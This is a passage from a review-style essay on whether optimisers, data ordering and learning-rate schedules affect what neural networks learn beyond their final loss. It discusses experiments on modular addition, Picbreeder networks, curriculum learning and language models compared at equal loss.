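The researchers had predicted this from how each optimiser handles interactions between weights. SGD and Adam adjust each weight as if the others were fixed, so the changes to several weights may all correct the same error and together overshoot. Shampoo partly accounts for how changing one weight affects the gradient of another, so it should overshoot less. Training on one task should then disturb fewer directions of the network's activity, leaving more free for the next.

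In a second experiment, networks learned to tell the digit 0 from 1, then 2 from 3, and so on, with one pass through the images of each pair. Afterwards, the network trained with Adam was accurate only on the last pair, even with a lower learning rate. The network trained with Shampoo also forgot a good deal but kept some accuracy on earlier pairs. Its representations of different digits overlapped less than those of the Adam network.

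In these experiments, the choice of optimiser affected how networks responded to further training, but the networks were not compared at matched loss, because each optimiser stopped at its own best point. The finding about rank also contrasts with the routing experiment. Shampoo produced a more compact network than SGD, while Spectral GD, a close relative of Shampoo, produced a less compact one. One study measured activity and the other a weight matrix, and they used different tasks. Even so, together they rule out the simple claim that optimisers of this family favour compact solutions, or that they favour scattered ones.

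Pascanu and colleagues also describe an optimiser designed to favour a chosen kind of solution. It multiplies each weight's step by a power of the weight's current size. With a power of 1, a weight of 0.01 moves a hundredth as far as a weight of 1 with the same gradient. Small weights therefore tend to stay small, and deleting many of them after training does little harm. The idea comes from an existing method that gets the same effect by rewriting each weight as a power of another number.

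Another family of optimisers uses curvature more directly. Newton's method takes long steps in directions where the slope changes slowly and short ones where it changes fast. L-BFGS approximates this by estimating the curvature from its most recent steps. Yu and Morozov (2026), in *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, compared L-BFGS with SGD on four small networks of different types, all trained on handwritten digits. For each optimiser and network, they trained 75 times and kept the 48 runs with the lowest training loss.

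L-BFGS reached considerably lower training losses than SGD. But in three of the four networks, its loss on test images rose sharply after an early minimum, which means it was overfitting. When Yu and Morozov used the weights from the point of lowest test loss, the two optimisers did about equally well on test images.

Even then, the L-BFGS solutions had larger weights and were further apart than the SGD solutions. Yu and Morozov also searched for the lowest-loss curved path between pairs of solutions and recorded the highest loss along it. This was higher between L-BFGS solutions than between SGD solutions in every network except the autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input and was the only network that didn't overfit.

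These experiments don't test behaviour beyond the average loss. They also don't isolate the effect of using curvature, because L-BFGS used the whole training set at every step, while SGD used batches of 64 images. The noise from small batches could explain part of the difference.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

For a few tasks, researchers can work out the procedure that a network has learned. The best-studied is modular addition, which is like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. Nanda and colleagues found that transformers learn to do this with angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) later found, in *The Clock and the Pizza*, that very similar networks often use a second method.

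Both methods place the numbers around a circle. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°, which gives the points (0.5, −0.866) and (0, 1). The Clock algorithm adds the angles by multiplying coordinates:

cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b = 0.866

sin(a + b) = sin a · cos b + cos a · sin b = 0.5

The point (0.866, 0.5) is at 30°, the position of 1.

The Pizza algorithm instead takes the average of the two points, which is (0.25, 0.067). This point is inside the circle at an angle of 15°, half the answer's angle of 30°. The sum 5 + 8 also equals 1, and the average of those two points is at 195°, in the opposite direction. The averages of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the network has to identify which line the average is on. Each answer therefore corresponds to two opposite slices of the circle, like slices of a pizza.

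Doubling the angle would do this, and the network approximates the doubling with absolute values, using the fact that |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. For 10 + 3, with x and y for the coordinates of the average, it computes

|x| − |y| = 0.183

(|x + y| − |x − y|) / √2 = 0.095

The point (0.183, 0.095) is at about 27°, where the nearest number is 1. The advantage of this method is that a layer of ReLU units can easily compute the absolute values it uses, whereas the Clock needs multiplication, which attention can supply.

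The Pizza algorithm fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although the two sums differ. Zhong and colleagues used arithmetic modulo 59, where no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs are still a problem. Their Pizza network handled these pairs by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. It got 32.8% of sums right with only one circle left in place, 91.4% with three, and 100% with all of them.

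This weakness also helps tell the algorithms apart. A Pizza network is less confident when its two inputs are far apart on the circle, while a Clock network's confidence doesn't depend on that distance. In one network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in each of the three main circles' outputs, and the Clock formula for about 75%.

Whether a network learns the Clock or the Pizza depends mainly on its architecture. Zhong and colleagues introduced a parameter that blends ordinary attention with a fixed version that treats all positions alike. Networks learned the Pizza when attention was close to fixed and the Clock when it was close to ordinary, with a fairly sharp change between. Wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention before they switched to the Clock. Many networks used neither algorithm, and only about a third of the one-layer networks that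 reached full accuracy arranged the numbers in circles.

These experiments show how little a network's behaviour can reveal about its internal workings. The networks compared all had perfect validation accuracy, and there are only 3,481 possible sums modulo 59, so there are no untested inputs on which their outputs could differ. The experiments did not compare optimisers, so they are not evidence that the optimiser determines which algorithm a network learns.

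McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the two algorithms are the same. They model it on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which finds a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a group of evenly spaced numbers, and 10 is the only number below 91 in both groups.

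Since 59 is prime, it has no such exact groups, but the circles provide approximate ones. One circle in the Pizza network had 0 next to 7 and 52, then 14 and 45. Another had 0 next to 20 and 39, then 40 and 19. When a neuron that responds most strongly around 0 on the first circle is strongly active, the number could be 45, 52, 0, 7 or 14. For a similar neuron on the second circle, it could be 19, 39, 0, 20 or 40, and only 0 is in both lists.

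McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of circles needed for a clear answer grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. They trained networks of one to four layers, including the Clock and Pizza designs, and found that nearly all first-layer neurons follow a simple wave around one circle. Replacing the neurons with fitted waves usually left accuracy intact.

They compare the remaining differences to those between two programs that search a network of links in the same order but store their lists differently. That seems fair, but the differences between Clock and Pizza are still real. Whether two networks have "the same" internals depends on how finely one describes them. At the coarse level, this is evidence for Betker's view, because networks with varied architectures and random seeds all learned one general method.

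### The same skull from two searches

The most striking example of networks that behave the same but differ internally comes from Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. They studied small networks that each draw a single picture. The network receives the coordinates of a point and its distance from the centre, and outputs the colour at that point. The picture therefore shows the network's behaviour on every possible input, and one can draw the activity of each neuron as a picture too.

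One of the networks Kumar and colleagues studied draws a skull and comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 images and chose one or more as parents, and an evolutionary algorithm mutated the networks that drew them, sometimes adding neurons and connections. Nobody set a target, and visitors often started from pictures that others had published. Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into an equivalent one with standard layers and gave it new random weights. They then trained it with SGD to draw the same skull, and the two pictures look identical.

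In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the mouth and the eyes. In the SGD network, the neurons produce irregular, patchy patterns, and symmetry appears only in the output.

Changing single weights shows the same contrast. In the Picbreeder network, changing one weight opens and closes the skull's mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. In the SGD network, changing a weight distorts the picture in ways that don't correspond to meaningful features like these. Kumar and colleagues chose which examples to print but released the complete set. They also checked that the disorder remains with ReLU units and when they examined combinations of neurons instead of single ones.

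They call the SGD network's internal representation fractured and entangled. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as symmetry, with several unconnected pieces, and entangled because pieces that should be independent affect each other. They hypothesise that training towards a fixed goal tends to produce such representations in large models too, and that this harms generalisation, creativity and later learning.

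The skull comparison doesn't show that SGD causes the fracturing, as Kumar and colleagues say. The two networks differ in the optimiser, whether the search had a fixed target, whether the network grew gradually, and whether people chose the intermediate steps. People may also have kept breeding the networks whose mutations gave interesting pictures, which would directly favour orderly networks. Kumar and colleagues expect evolutionary algorithms with a fixed target to produce fracturing too.

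The obvious control would be to evolve a network towards the finished skull image. But Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, note that evolution with a single objective fails to reproduce known Picbreeder images, although gradient descent on a network of fixed design reproduces them well. Their experiment replaced Picbreeder's visitors with AI models that can view images. It compared the resulting pictures but did not compare how orderly the networks were inside.

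In a follow-up, *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) changed the architecture and the optimiser separately. They first kept the skull network's sparse wiring, reset the adjustable weights to random values and retrained them. With suitable settings, Adam produced partly symmetrical neurons. Gradient training can therefore find more orderly solutions when the wiring suits them, though it never recovered the original solution.

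They also started from densely connected networks and repeatedly removed one of any two neurons with nearly identical activity, retraining after each round. This cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its neurons more symmetrical. To measure the effect, they changed each remaining weight slightly and used an AI model to judge whether the picture still showed the same object. The score is the share of weights that could be changed without losing the object.

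Three standard pruning methods that left the same number of weights scored zero on pictures of a skull, a butterfly and an apple, so the score depended more on which connections remained than on how many. With every optimiser, the score also peaked at a particular number of layers, different for each picture, and fell quickly with more or fewer layers.

With the architecture fixed, Muon gave higher scores than Adam. It also reached a lower training loss, and the differences in score accompanied the differences in loss. The loss-only version of the claim predicts this pattern, so the result isn't evidence that the optimiser has a separate effect. One might have expected Muon to score lower, because in the routing experiment a simplified Muon failed to find the shared structure that SGD found.

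### From toy tasks to large models

Experiments like these can show that an effect is possible but not how often it occurs, because their designers chose data that don't settle an important question, such as what to do with 35 of 49 pairings. Dragutinović and colleagues ask whether the text used to train language models has similar gaps. It probably does, but nobody knows how many of them matter.

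In practice, developers of large language models choose between AdamW and Muon, not between SGD and Muon. Dragutinović and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to train at large scale with SGD, because the runs become unstable. In the circle task, AdamW and Muon both failed on the unseen skip.

The evidence about internal workings is the hardest to extend to language models. Researchers can test a network on all 3,481 sums modulo 59, or view a skull network's entire output, and so be sure that two networks behave identically. No such check exists for language models, so an internal difference between two of them may come with a difference in behaviour that nobody has found.

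Kumar and colleagues offer the example of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, which added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials but got chickens, ducks and geese wrong in all three. They take this as a sign that the model had separate mechanisms for the same sum. But six trials are very few, and the comparison is between two questions put to one model, not two ways of training it.

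## Experiments that change only the order of the data

Reordering the examples tests Betker's claim most directly, because the dataset stays the same. The parity proofs show that order can determine whether a network learns a task at all, but theorists chose that task because it is hard. Experiments with ordinary text and images show how much order matters elsewhere.

### Why A then B differs from B then A

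Suppose a network takes one gradient step on batch A and then one on batch B. The step on A moves the weights, so the computer works out B's gradient at a different point from the one where training started. LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, writes this out for SGD. With starting weights θ, learning rate η and H for the matrix of second derivatives of a batch's loss (its curvature), B's gradient after the step on A is approximately

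∇L_B(θ) − η H_B ∇L_A(θ)

The first term is B's gradient at the starting point, and the second is the change due to the step on A. Repeating the calculation with the batches swapped and subtracting gives the gap between the two end points:

η² (H_B ∇L_A − H_A ∇L_B)

A model with a single weight w has a loss of ½(w − 1)² on A and ½w² on B. Training starts at w = 0 with a learning rate of 0.5. If A comes first, w moves to 0.5 and then back to 0.25. If B comes first, w stays at 0 and then moves to 0.5.

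In this example the difference is temporary because the total loss is bowl-shaped, so with many passes and a shrinking learning rate both orders end at w = 0.5. But a neural network's loss has many low points, and a small early difference can lead training to a different low point. The size of the difference depends on the square of the learning rate, so a single swap usually has little effect. Over many random orders the differences point in different directions and largely cancel, but if the same order repeats, they can add up.

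The optimiser's stored averages also retain information about earlier gradients, as the survey *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026) points out. At Adam's usual settings, a gradient's weight in the running average of gradients halves about every 7 steps, and its weight in the running average of squared gradients halves about every 700. The survey recommends comparing pairs of runs that share a seed, and stating whether the stored averages were kept or reset between phases.

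### Sorted text for language models

Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining: An Analysis of Learning Dynamics*, trained models of the Pythia family on 300 billion tokens from the Pile, a public text collection. They cut the text into samples of 2,048 tokens and changed only the order of the samples, which was either random or sorted by the age at which people typically learn the words, by word frequency, or by the variety of verbs. They compared all four orders on models with 14 million to 410 million weights, but only random order and verb variety on a model with 1 billion weights.

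Elgaar and Amiri recorded 14 statistics of the weights at regular intervals to compare the course of training, and fitted a statistical model that divides training into five phases. The smallest models went through the same sequence of phases under every ordering, but spent different amounts of time in each phase. The comparison is coarse, since two networks could pass through the same phases while learning different things.

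Order did affect how stable the small models were. Late in training, the output layers of models with up to 160 million weights degenerated when the data was in random order, and their loss rose again. Sorting the data largely prevented this. The direction of sorting also mattered, since reversing the verb-variety order removed its late advantage in accuracy. At 410 million weights the differences had almost disappeared, and Elgaar and Amiri don't treat the 1-billion-weight runs as evidence of a lasting benefit.

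The effects on skills were inconsistent. BLiMP is a set of grammar tests that check whether a model gives a correct sentence a higher probability than an incorrect one. On one type of BLiMP question, the verb-variety order raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points on average, though not at 410 million weights. The word-frequency order lowered accuracy by about 14 points on phrases such as "at most". These are among the largest differences on a long list of tests, and only the two smallest models had repeated runs, so some may be due to chance.

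Sorting by difficulty also sorted the text by source. The word-frequency order put more code early, more medical abstracts in the middle and more general web text late. So the experiment doesn't show whether difficulty or source caused the effects. This matters for anyone designing a curriculum, but less for Betker's claim, because the set of samples was the same either way.

Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Random Sampling*, found more lasting gains. They trained over 200 models, most of them with 0.5 billion weights on 10 billion tokens of web text, and measured average accuracy on eight benchmarks. In the simplest experiment, every model received the same text, either shuffled or sorted from easy to hard by one of six measures. Most of the sorted orders beat the shuffled baseline early on, but finished level with it or slightly ahead. Sorting by vocabulary diversity gave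 a best score 1.8% above the baseline's, with 17.9% fewer steps. Across all the experiments, including some that drew a different sample of text for the curriculum, the reduction in steps ranged from 18% to 45%.

Some sorted runs peaked before they reached the hardest text, so the benefit might have come from leaving that text out. To test this, Zhang and colleagues took the text that three of the models had seen before their peaks, shuffled it and trained again. Models trained on these shuffled subsets did better than those trained on the full shuffled dataset, but not as well as those trained on the same subsets in order. Part of the gain therefore came from leaving text out, and the rest from the order.

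The gain also persisted after the curriculum ended. When 10 billion sorted tokens were followed by 10 billion new shuffled tokens, models scored up to 3.5% higher than a model trained on shuffled text throughout. A model with 3 billion weights gained 2.0% over 40 billion tokens, and a 0.5-billion-weight model was still about 3.1% ahead at 100 billion. Zhang and colleagues ran six of the main settings three times and got consistent results. However, models this small score close to chance on some of the benchmarks. One of their 0.5-billion-weight models scored 19% and 18% on two four-choice tests and 49% on a two-choice test, so the differences in the average probably come from only a few of the eight benchmarks.

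### Sorting by influence

The largest reported gains come from Schoenegger, Thoma and colleagues (2025), in *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data*. They used datasets of about 10 million words, a tiny amount for a language model, and trained for the equivalent of ten passes. They first trained a model in random order, then scored each document by how closely its gradient matched the average gradient of the whole dataset, and built curricula from these scores. Compared with random order, accuracy rose by up to 12.42 percentage points for RoBERTa models (126 million weights), which fill in missing words, and by up to 4.62 points for Llama models (97 million weights), which predict the next token.

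The curriculum that produced the 12.42-point gain dropped the least influential half of the documents in each pass and shuffled the rest, so it changed the data, and the gain is not an effect of order. A different curriculum kept all the documents and sorted them by rising influence. It raised RoBERTa's accuracy on the same dataset from 46.6% to 55.3%, but RoBERTa's baseline was low, since the Llama model reached 54.1% there with the documents in random order.

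The 4.62-point gain did come from sorting the data, but the baseline was weak. The Llama model trained on randomly ordered data had a higher loss on held-out text at the end of training than at the start, so training it for less time or tuning it better might have closed much of the gap. Schoenegger and colleagues trained only one model per setting.

Schoenegger and colleagues also found that neither sorting examples by rising influence nor sorting them by falling influence was consistently better. If the models had benefited from seeing easy examples first, the direction should have mattered. They suggest that sorting may instead help by putting similar examples in the same batch.

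### Late examples and small learning rates

Most developers lower the learning rate towards the end of training, so late examples move the weights less. Changing the order therefore also changes how much each example moves the weights.

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, tested this by training a model with 1.5 billion weights on 30 billion tokens, sorted from low to high quality. Their standard schedule lowered the learning rate from 0.003 to 0.00001, so the model saw the best text when the rate was as little as one three-hundredth of its peak. With a constant learning rate, sorting gave a clearly lower validation loss than shuffling. The advantage shrank as they made the decline longer or steeper. The validation text was also high quality, which favours any order that ends with such text.

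Sorting the text, letting the learning rate fall only moderately, and averaging the weights from the last few checkpoints together raised the average benchmark score by 1.64% over shuffled text with the standard schedule. The gain can't be attributed to the order alone, because the comparison also changes the schedule and the averaging.

For AdamW, one can work out how much each step still counts at the end. Weight decay multiplies the existing weights by 1 − ηλ at every step, so the update made at step t enters the final weights with the factor

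ηₜ (1 − ηₜ₊₁λ)(1 − ηₜ₊₂λ) … (1 − η_Tλ)

where T is the last step. With a constant learning rate, this factor is largest for the last examples. If the rate falls to zero, the last examples count for almost nothing and the factor peaks earlier. With a rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1, an update loses about 63% of its size over the next 10,000 steps.

*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) reports that the timescale of this fading governs how well a finished model fits the batches from each part of its training. In otherwise similar runs, the experimenters placed the same high-quality text in a different tenth of training each time. The validation loss was lowest when the text came in the part of training whose batches the finished model fitted best. If the learning rate drops in sudden steps, that part can come well before the end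 of training.

The learning-rate schedule can reverse which order is best. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports experiments in which a model with 630 million weights trained on 200 billion tokens of web text, then on 21 billion more tokens that included a fixed amount of mathematical text. When the learning rate fell throughout this second stage, spreading the mathematics out among web text gave a lower final loss on mathematics than saving it for the end, but saving it for the end was better when the learning rate stayed constant. The same reversal appeared in a model with a different architecture and 3 billion weights. In all 19 sets of runs that varied when the learning rate fell, keeping it high until well after the mathematics had begun worked best.

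The learning-rate schedule may matter much less when the data are unchanged. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares three schedules, which produced essentially the same validation loss and similar benchmark scores. Raising the share of curated text in the last 10% of training improved the score when the learning rate fell rapidly late in training, but slightly lowered it under a cosine schedule, in which the rate falls gradually from the start. That test changed the proportions of the data as well as their timing.

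These results suggest that the curriculum gains Zhang and colleagues found with a fixed learning rate might shrink under the schedules most developers use, which lower the rate during training. Elgaar and Amiri kept Pythia's original settings for every ordering, including a learning-rate schedule chosen for shuffled text, so their experiments may understate what a good order can do.

### Opposite histories, then identical training

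The language-model experiments mostly measure loss and accuracy. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) looked for lasting differences inside small image classifiers trained on MNIST. Each pair of networks started from identical weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned the two groups in the opposite order. Both then trained on the same balanced set of all ten digits, with the same batches in the same order. Mutlu reset the optimiser's stored averages before this shared phase, so any remaining effect of the early order had to come through the weights.

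Within 10,000 shared updates, both networks in 16 of 20 pairs were at least 97% accurate, and their accuracies differed by at most 0.2 percentage points. The networks in these pairs still had different representations, with an average score of 0.139 on Mutlu's measure, which is 1 minus the average CKA of two layers and would be 0 for identical representations. Their predictions disagreed on 3.06% of images. Further training did not remove the difference. In five pairs that continued to 50,000 shared updates, the average score was 0.190 and the predictions disagreed on 2.93% of images.

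A disagreement of 3% is large for networks this accurate. After 10,000 shared updates, the two groups of networks averaged error rates of 1.40% and 1.52%, so a typical pair could disagree on at most about 2.9% of images. The average disagreement was 2.74%. If these figures refer to the same test images, the networks in a pair made almost entirely different mistakes. The networks matched in accuracy, but their losses may have differed.

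Mutlu also tested whether the differing representations contained the same information about the digits, by freezing the networks and training a new linear classifier on each one's last hidden layer. With 500 labelled images per digit, the average difference in accuracy between the two training histories was only 0.09 percentage points. With 50 images per digit, the networks that had started with 0 to 4 were 0.58 points ahead (p = 0.027), and they stayed ahead when Mutlu repeated the test with other starting weights for the classifier. The early order therefore had a small effect on the new classifier's accuracy, but only when labels were scarce.

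Mutlu doesn't report an important baseline: the score for two networks with the same history that differed only in ordinary randomness, such as the shuffling of the images. Kwok and colleagues found that even tiny disturbances early in training make otherwise identical runs diverge, so any early difference might produce a score of about 0.139. If so, the experiment would show that networks remain different once they have diverged, but not that the order of the digits has a special effect. The 50-image result is better evidence for an effect of order, because ordinary randomness would not consistently favour one history.

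A control experiment ruled out the explanation that the effect depends on learning separate groups of digits. Mutlu trained five pairs of networks on upright and rotated images of all ten digits, with the two networks in each pair seeing the sets in opposite orders. All five pairs matched in accuracy, and their average score was 0.162. Mutlu also replaced the ReLU units, which can become permanently inactive, with a version that always passes on some gradient. This lowered the score at 50,000 updates from 0.155 to 0.115, but with only five pairs the difference was not statistically significant.

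### An order that shapes the solution

LeDoux designed an experiment in which the order of the data contains information that the network uses. The task is addition modulo 9,973, and the training set contains 300,000 of the 99 million possible sums, or about 0.3%. A small transformer received these sums in one of four orders. The stride order sorted them by the remainder of the first number when divided by 99, and then by that number, so that most neighbouring values were 99 apart.

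| Order of the sums | Accuracy on new sums | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|
| Stride order, the same in every pass | 99.5% | 487 |
| One random order, the same in every pass | 99.5% | 659 |
| A new random order in every pass | 0.30% | 5,000 |
| Sorted by answer | 0.01% | 5,000 |

The stride order also affected the solution the network learned. Like the networks that learned the Clock and Pizza algorithms, this one arranged the numbers around circles. On its main circle at the start of training, each number n was at n × 101/9,973 of a full turn. Adding 99 to a number moves it by 99 × 101/9,973, or 1.003 turns, so numbers that are 99 apart land almost on the same point. The spacing of 99 exists only between neighbouring sums, so the network can only have learned it from their order. The same circle appeared with all six seeds LeDoux tried, although each seed also changed the selection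 of sums. The fixed random order led to different circles, so the order of the examples caused internal differences between two networks with 99.5% accuracy.

LeDoux ran the reshuffled baseline with only one seed, and that run might have generalised with more than 5,000 passes. A fixed order also keeps the same examples together in a batch, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of their order from the effect of their grouping. Keeping the contents of each batch fixed and shuffling the order of the batches would separate the two.

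The result also depends on scarce data. With a modulus of 97 and about a quarter of all sums in the training set, the network trained on reshuffled data learned the task too. Averaged over five seeds, the network trained in a fixed order needed only 9% to 32% fewer passes, depending on the weight decay. LeDoux notes that modular addition is an unusual task because almost any fixed order of the numbers contains some repeating pattern that helps to solve it. Language models also see most of their pretraining text only once or a few times, so a repeated order has little chance to build up an effect.

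### Speed, final skill and internal workings

The evidence is strongest for order's effect on training speed. Language models reached a given score sooner when trained on sorted text, and networks learning modular addition needed fewer passes over the data when the order was fixed, even on the version that every network could learn.

Changing the order of the data changes the final skill of language models with at least half a billion weights by a few per cent at most, and the effect depends on the learning-rate schedule. Effects are larger in very small models, or when a model repeats a small dataset many times. LeDoux's network trained on reshuffled data memorised its training sums without learning to add, so in that experiment the order determined whether the network learned to add within the training budget.

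The best evidence that data order affects a network's internal workings comes from modular addition, where one ordering produced the same main circle with every seed. Mutlu's networks also stayed different internally, but there was no baseline for ordinary randomness, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to order.

These results are evidence against the strong version of Betker's claim at realistic training lengths. They are weaker evidence about the loss-only version, because none of the language-model experiments compared different orders at the same loss. A better order may have raised a model's benchmark scores by a few points only because it led to a lower loss.

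## Language models compared at equal pretraining loss

Comparing language models at equal pretraining loss can separate the effect of the training procedure from the effect of a lower loss. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that models matched this way perform alike.

### Loss-to-loss curves

Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured two losses for each model. The validation loss is the model's loss on general text, such as web pages. The test loss is its loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions, with the question as context. Both fall during training, so checkpoints (copies of the model saved along the way) trace a curve on a graph of test loss against validation loss. A shifted power law describes most of these curves well:

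L_test = K (L_val − E_val)^κ + E_test

Here E_val and E_test are the lowest losses that models trained on a given dataset can reach on the two kinds of text, and K and κ set the curve's steepness and shape. With the invented values E_val = 2, E_test = 2.5, K = 1.5 and κ = 0.8, lowering the validation loss from 3 to 2.5 lowers the test loss from 4.00 to 3.36.

They fitted each curve to 200 to 800 checkpoints from models with several sizes and random seeds. Then they changed one aspect of training, trained new models from scratch and checked whether the new checkpoints fell on the old curve. If the loss-only version of Betker's claim is right, a new training procedure can move a model along the curve faster or further but can't shift the curve.

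Across more than 6,000 checkpoints, only the training data shifted the curve substantially. Even removing duplicate documents from the Pile moved it slightly. It usually made little difference to change the tokeniser, which cuts text into tokens, or to replace Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which carries a running summary of the text forward instead of using attention. Model size, the length of text the model reads at once and the optimiser settings had no visible effect.

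Two of the Llama models show how much the data matter. One was trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and the other on C4, a more general web collection. Both had an average validation loss of 3.58 over five kinds of text, but their average test losses were 4.04 and 4.78.

### How much the curves cover

Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested a narrow range of optimisers. They meant to compare Adam with AdamW, but most Adam runs failed to converge, so they excluded Adam. The remaining runs all used AdamW, with two learning-rate schedules, two learning rates (0.0003 and 0.003) and two weight decays (0.033 and 0.1). The models they trained had at most about 420 million weights, though they also used some published models. They acknowledge that an optimisation strategy unlike current practice might produce a different curve.

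The comparison of architectures also contains an exception. When trained on FineWeb-Edu, Llama had a lower average validation loss than Mamba (3.58 against 3.63) but a higher test loss (4.04 against 3.88). A slightly smaller pair of models showed the same reversal. Both models in the larger pair had a loss of 2.90 on held-out FineWeb-Edu text, but on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, Llama's loss was 5.73 and Mamba's was 5.27. The two architectures showed no comparable gap when trained on C4 or the Pile.

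A difference of 0.16 in average test loss is much smaller than the difference of 0.74 between the two datasets. It is also easy to miss on a graph that covers much of training, because the losses fall by far more over that period. So the curves show that architecture matters less than data, but not that models with equal loss are equally good.

The curves also describe losses rather than capabilities. Mamba's losses on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, fit the power law well even though the model never did better than chance. If two models are both guessing, their equal accuracy doesn't show whether the training procedure affects what a model can do.

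Mayilvahanan and colleagues themselves cite a method that does shift the curve, called layer stacking, which Saunshi and colleagues studied in 2024. Training starts with a shallow network and deepens it in stages, initialising the deeper network from the layers of the shallower one. This changed how pretraining loss translated into accuracy on other tasks. People use layer stacking to save computing power, so it is a more serious counterexample than a procedure designed to fail.

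### Wider searches, and Muon against AdamW

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of settings in *Small-Scale Experiments*. They trained models with 4 million to 268 million weights on FineWeb-Edu, choosing the learning rate (0.00001 to 0.1), weight decay (0.0001 to 1) and batch size (64 to 4,096) at random. Some experiments also randomized the architecture. Models with the same loss had a similar spread of benchmark scores. On some tasks, scores didn't improve steadily as the loss fell, but models of different sizes still followed the same curve.

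Lourie and colleagues call this the perplexity-capability correspondence (perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss) and assume it in the rest of their work. A similar spread of scores is a weaker result than equal scores, because two models with the same loss can still score at opposite ends of that spread. All the runs used AdamW and the same random seeds, and models this small can do little on the harder benchmarks.

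The number of passes through the data seems to matter little as well. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared models trained on the same text several times with models trained on paraphrases of it. On every task, models with 14 million to 600 million weights fell on one curve of benchmark score against validation loss.

None of this work changed the optimiser. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*, made the most direct comparison of Muon and AdamW at equal loss, using models with 3 billion weights. They plotted average loss on benchmark tasks against pretraining loss for checkpoints from both optimisers, and the two curves almost completely overlapped. Muon finished with a pretraining loss 0.029 lower than AdamW's and an average accuracy 2.3 percentage points higher, and the lower loss seems to account for the higher accuracy. They note that the two optimisers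 produce measurably different weights, but they found no sign that this difference helped on later tasks.

They also cite *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that models trained with optimisers like Muon perform as well on later tasks as other models with the same loss. That study compared AdamW with ten carefully tuned alternatives, mainly on speed. To reach a given loss, AdamW needed about 1.4 times as many tokens as the best alternatives in models with 0.1 billion weights, but only 1.1 times as many in models with 1.2 billion. If this trend continues, the choice of optimiser will have less effect even on the loss in larger models.

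Wen and colleagues also found that the ranking of optimisers can change as the learning rate falls, so comparisons of unfinished models can mislead. The overlapping curves for Muon and AdamW could mislead in this way, because a checkpoint from the middle of one run may have the same loss as one near the end of another. The curves also average over tasks, so gains on one task could hide losses on another.

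Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, appear to contradict this result. They trained GPT-2 models with 124 million and 354 million weights on web text. The models trained with Muon predicted text with added typing errors better than those trained with Adam. The Muon models also reached a lower perplexity after fine-tuning on three collections of instructions, even though all the fine-tuning used Adam.

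But Ruan and colleagues gave both optimisers the same training budget and did not match the models' losses. Muon usually reaches a lower loss on the same budget, which may alone explain why its models did better. Their evidence at equal loss is a theorem that, at any given training loss, Muon separates the correct class from the other classes by a wider average margin than Adam does. The proof covers a single linear layer with an idealised arrangement of classes, and it removes momentum from both optimisers.

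The GPT-2 models did differ internally. Their activity varied along more directions when they were trained with Muon, with an effective rank averaging 16.0 across layers, compared with 11.1 for Adam. Work by Zhang and colleagues suggests that such differences can matter. They mixed the weights of models trained with AdamW and Muon along the low-loss paths between them, and some of the mixtures did better on unfamiliar data.

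### Models at the lowest possible loss

In 2022, before Muon existed, Liu, Xie and colleagues tested whether language models with equal pretraining loss can differ in important ways (*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*). They used artificial text because nobody knows the lowest possible loss for real text. One dataset came from a random grammar that builds sentences as trees, another from a simpler process with hidden states, and a third from an existing language model. For each dataset, they could calculate the true probability of every word and therefore the entropy, which is the lowest possible loss.

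The models learned to fill in a hidden word. The lowest possible loss on the dataset from the random grammar is 3.196, and a transformer with 235 million weights reached 3.204. The researchers then tested what the models had learned about the grammar, usually by training a linear classifier on a model's internal activity to identify a symbol in each sentence's parse tree.

Three methods produced language models with almost the same pretraining loss but different accuracy on later tasks. The first was to continue training after the loss had stopped falling, which raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on a task from the grammar dataset and by 4.0 on one from the hidden-state dataset. The second was to use a larger model, which raised accuracy by 2.0 to 6.9 points. The third was adversarial training, which added an objective that made the model worse at the later tasks while keeping its pretraining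 loss low.

They also considered an imaginary model that is a look-up table. For each sentence with a hidden word, it stores the exact probability of every possible word and uses these probabilities as its internal representation. It has the lowest possible pretraining loss. They didn't need to build the table, because they could calculate the probabilities and train a classifier on them directly.

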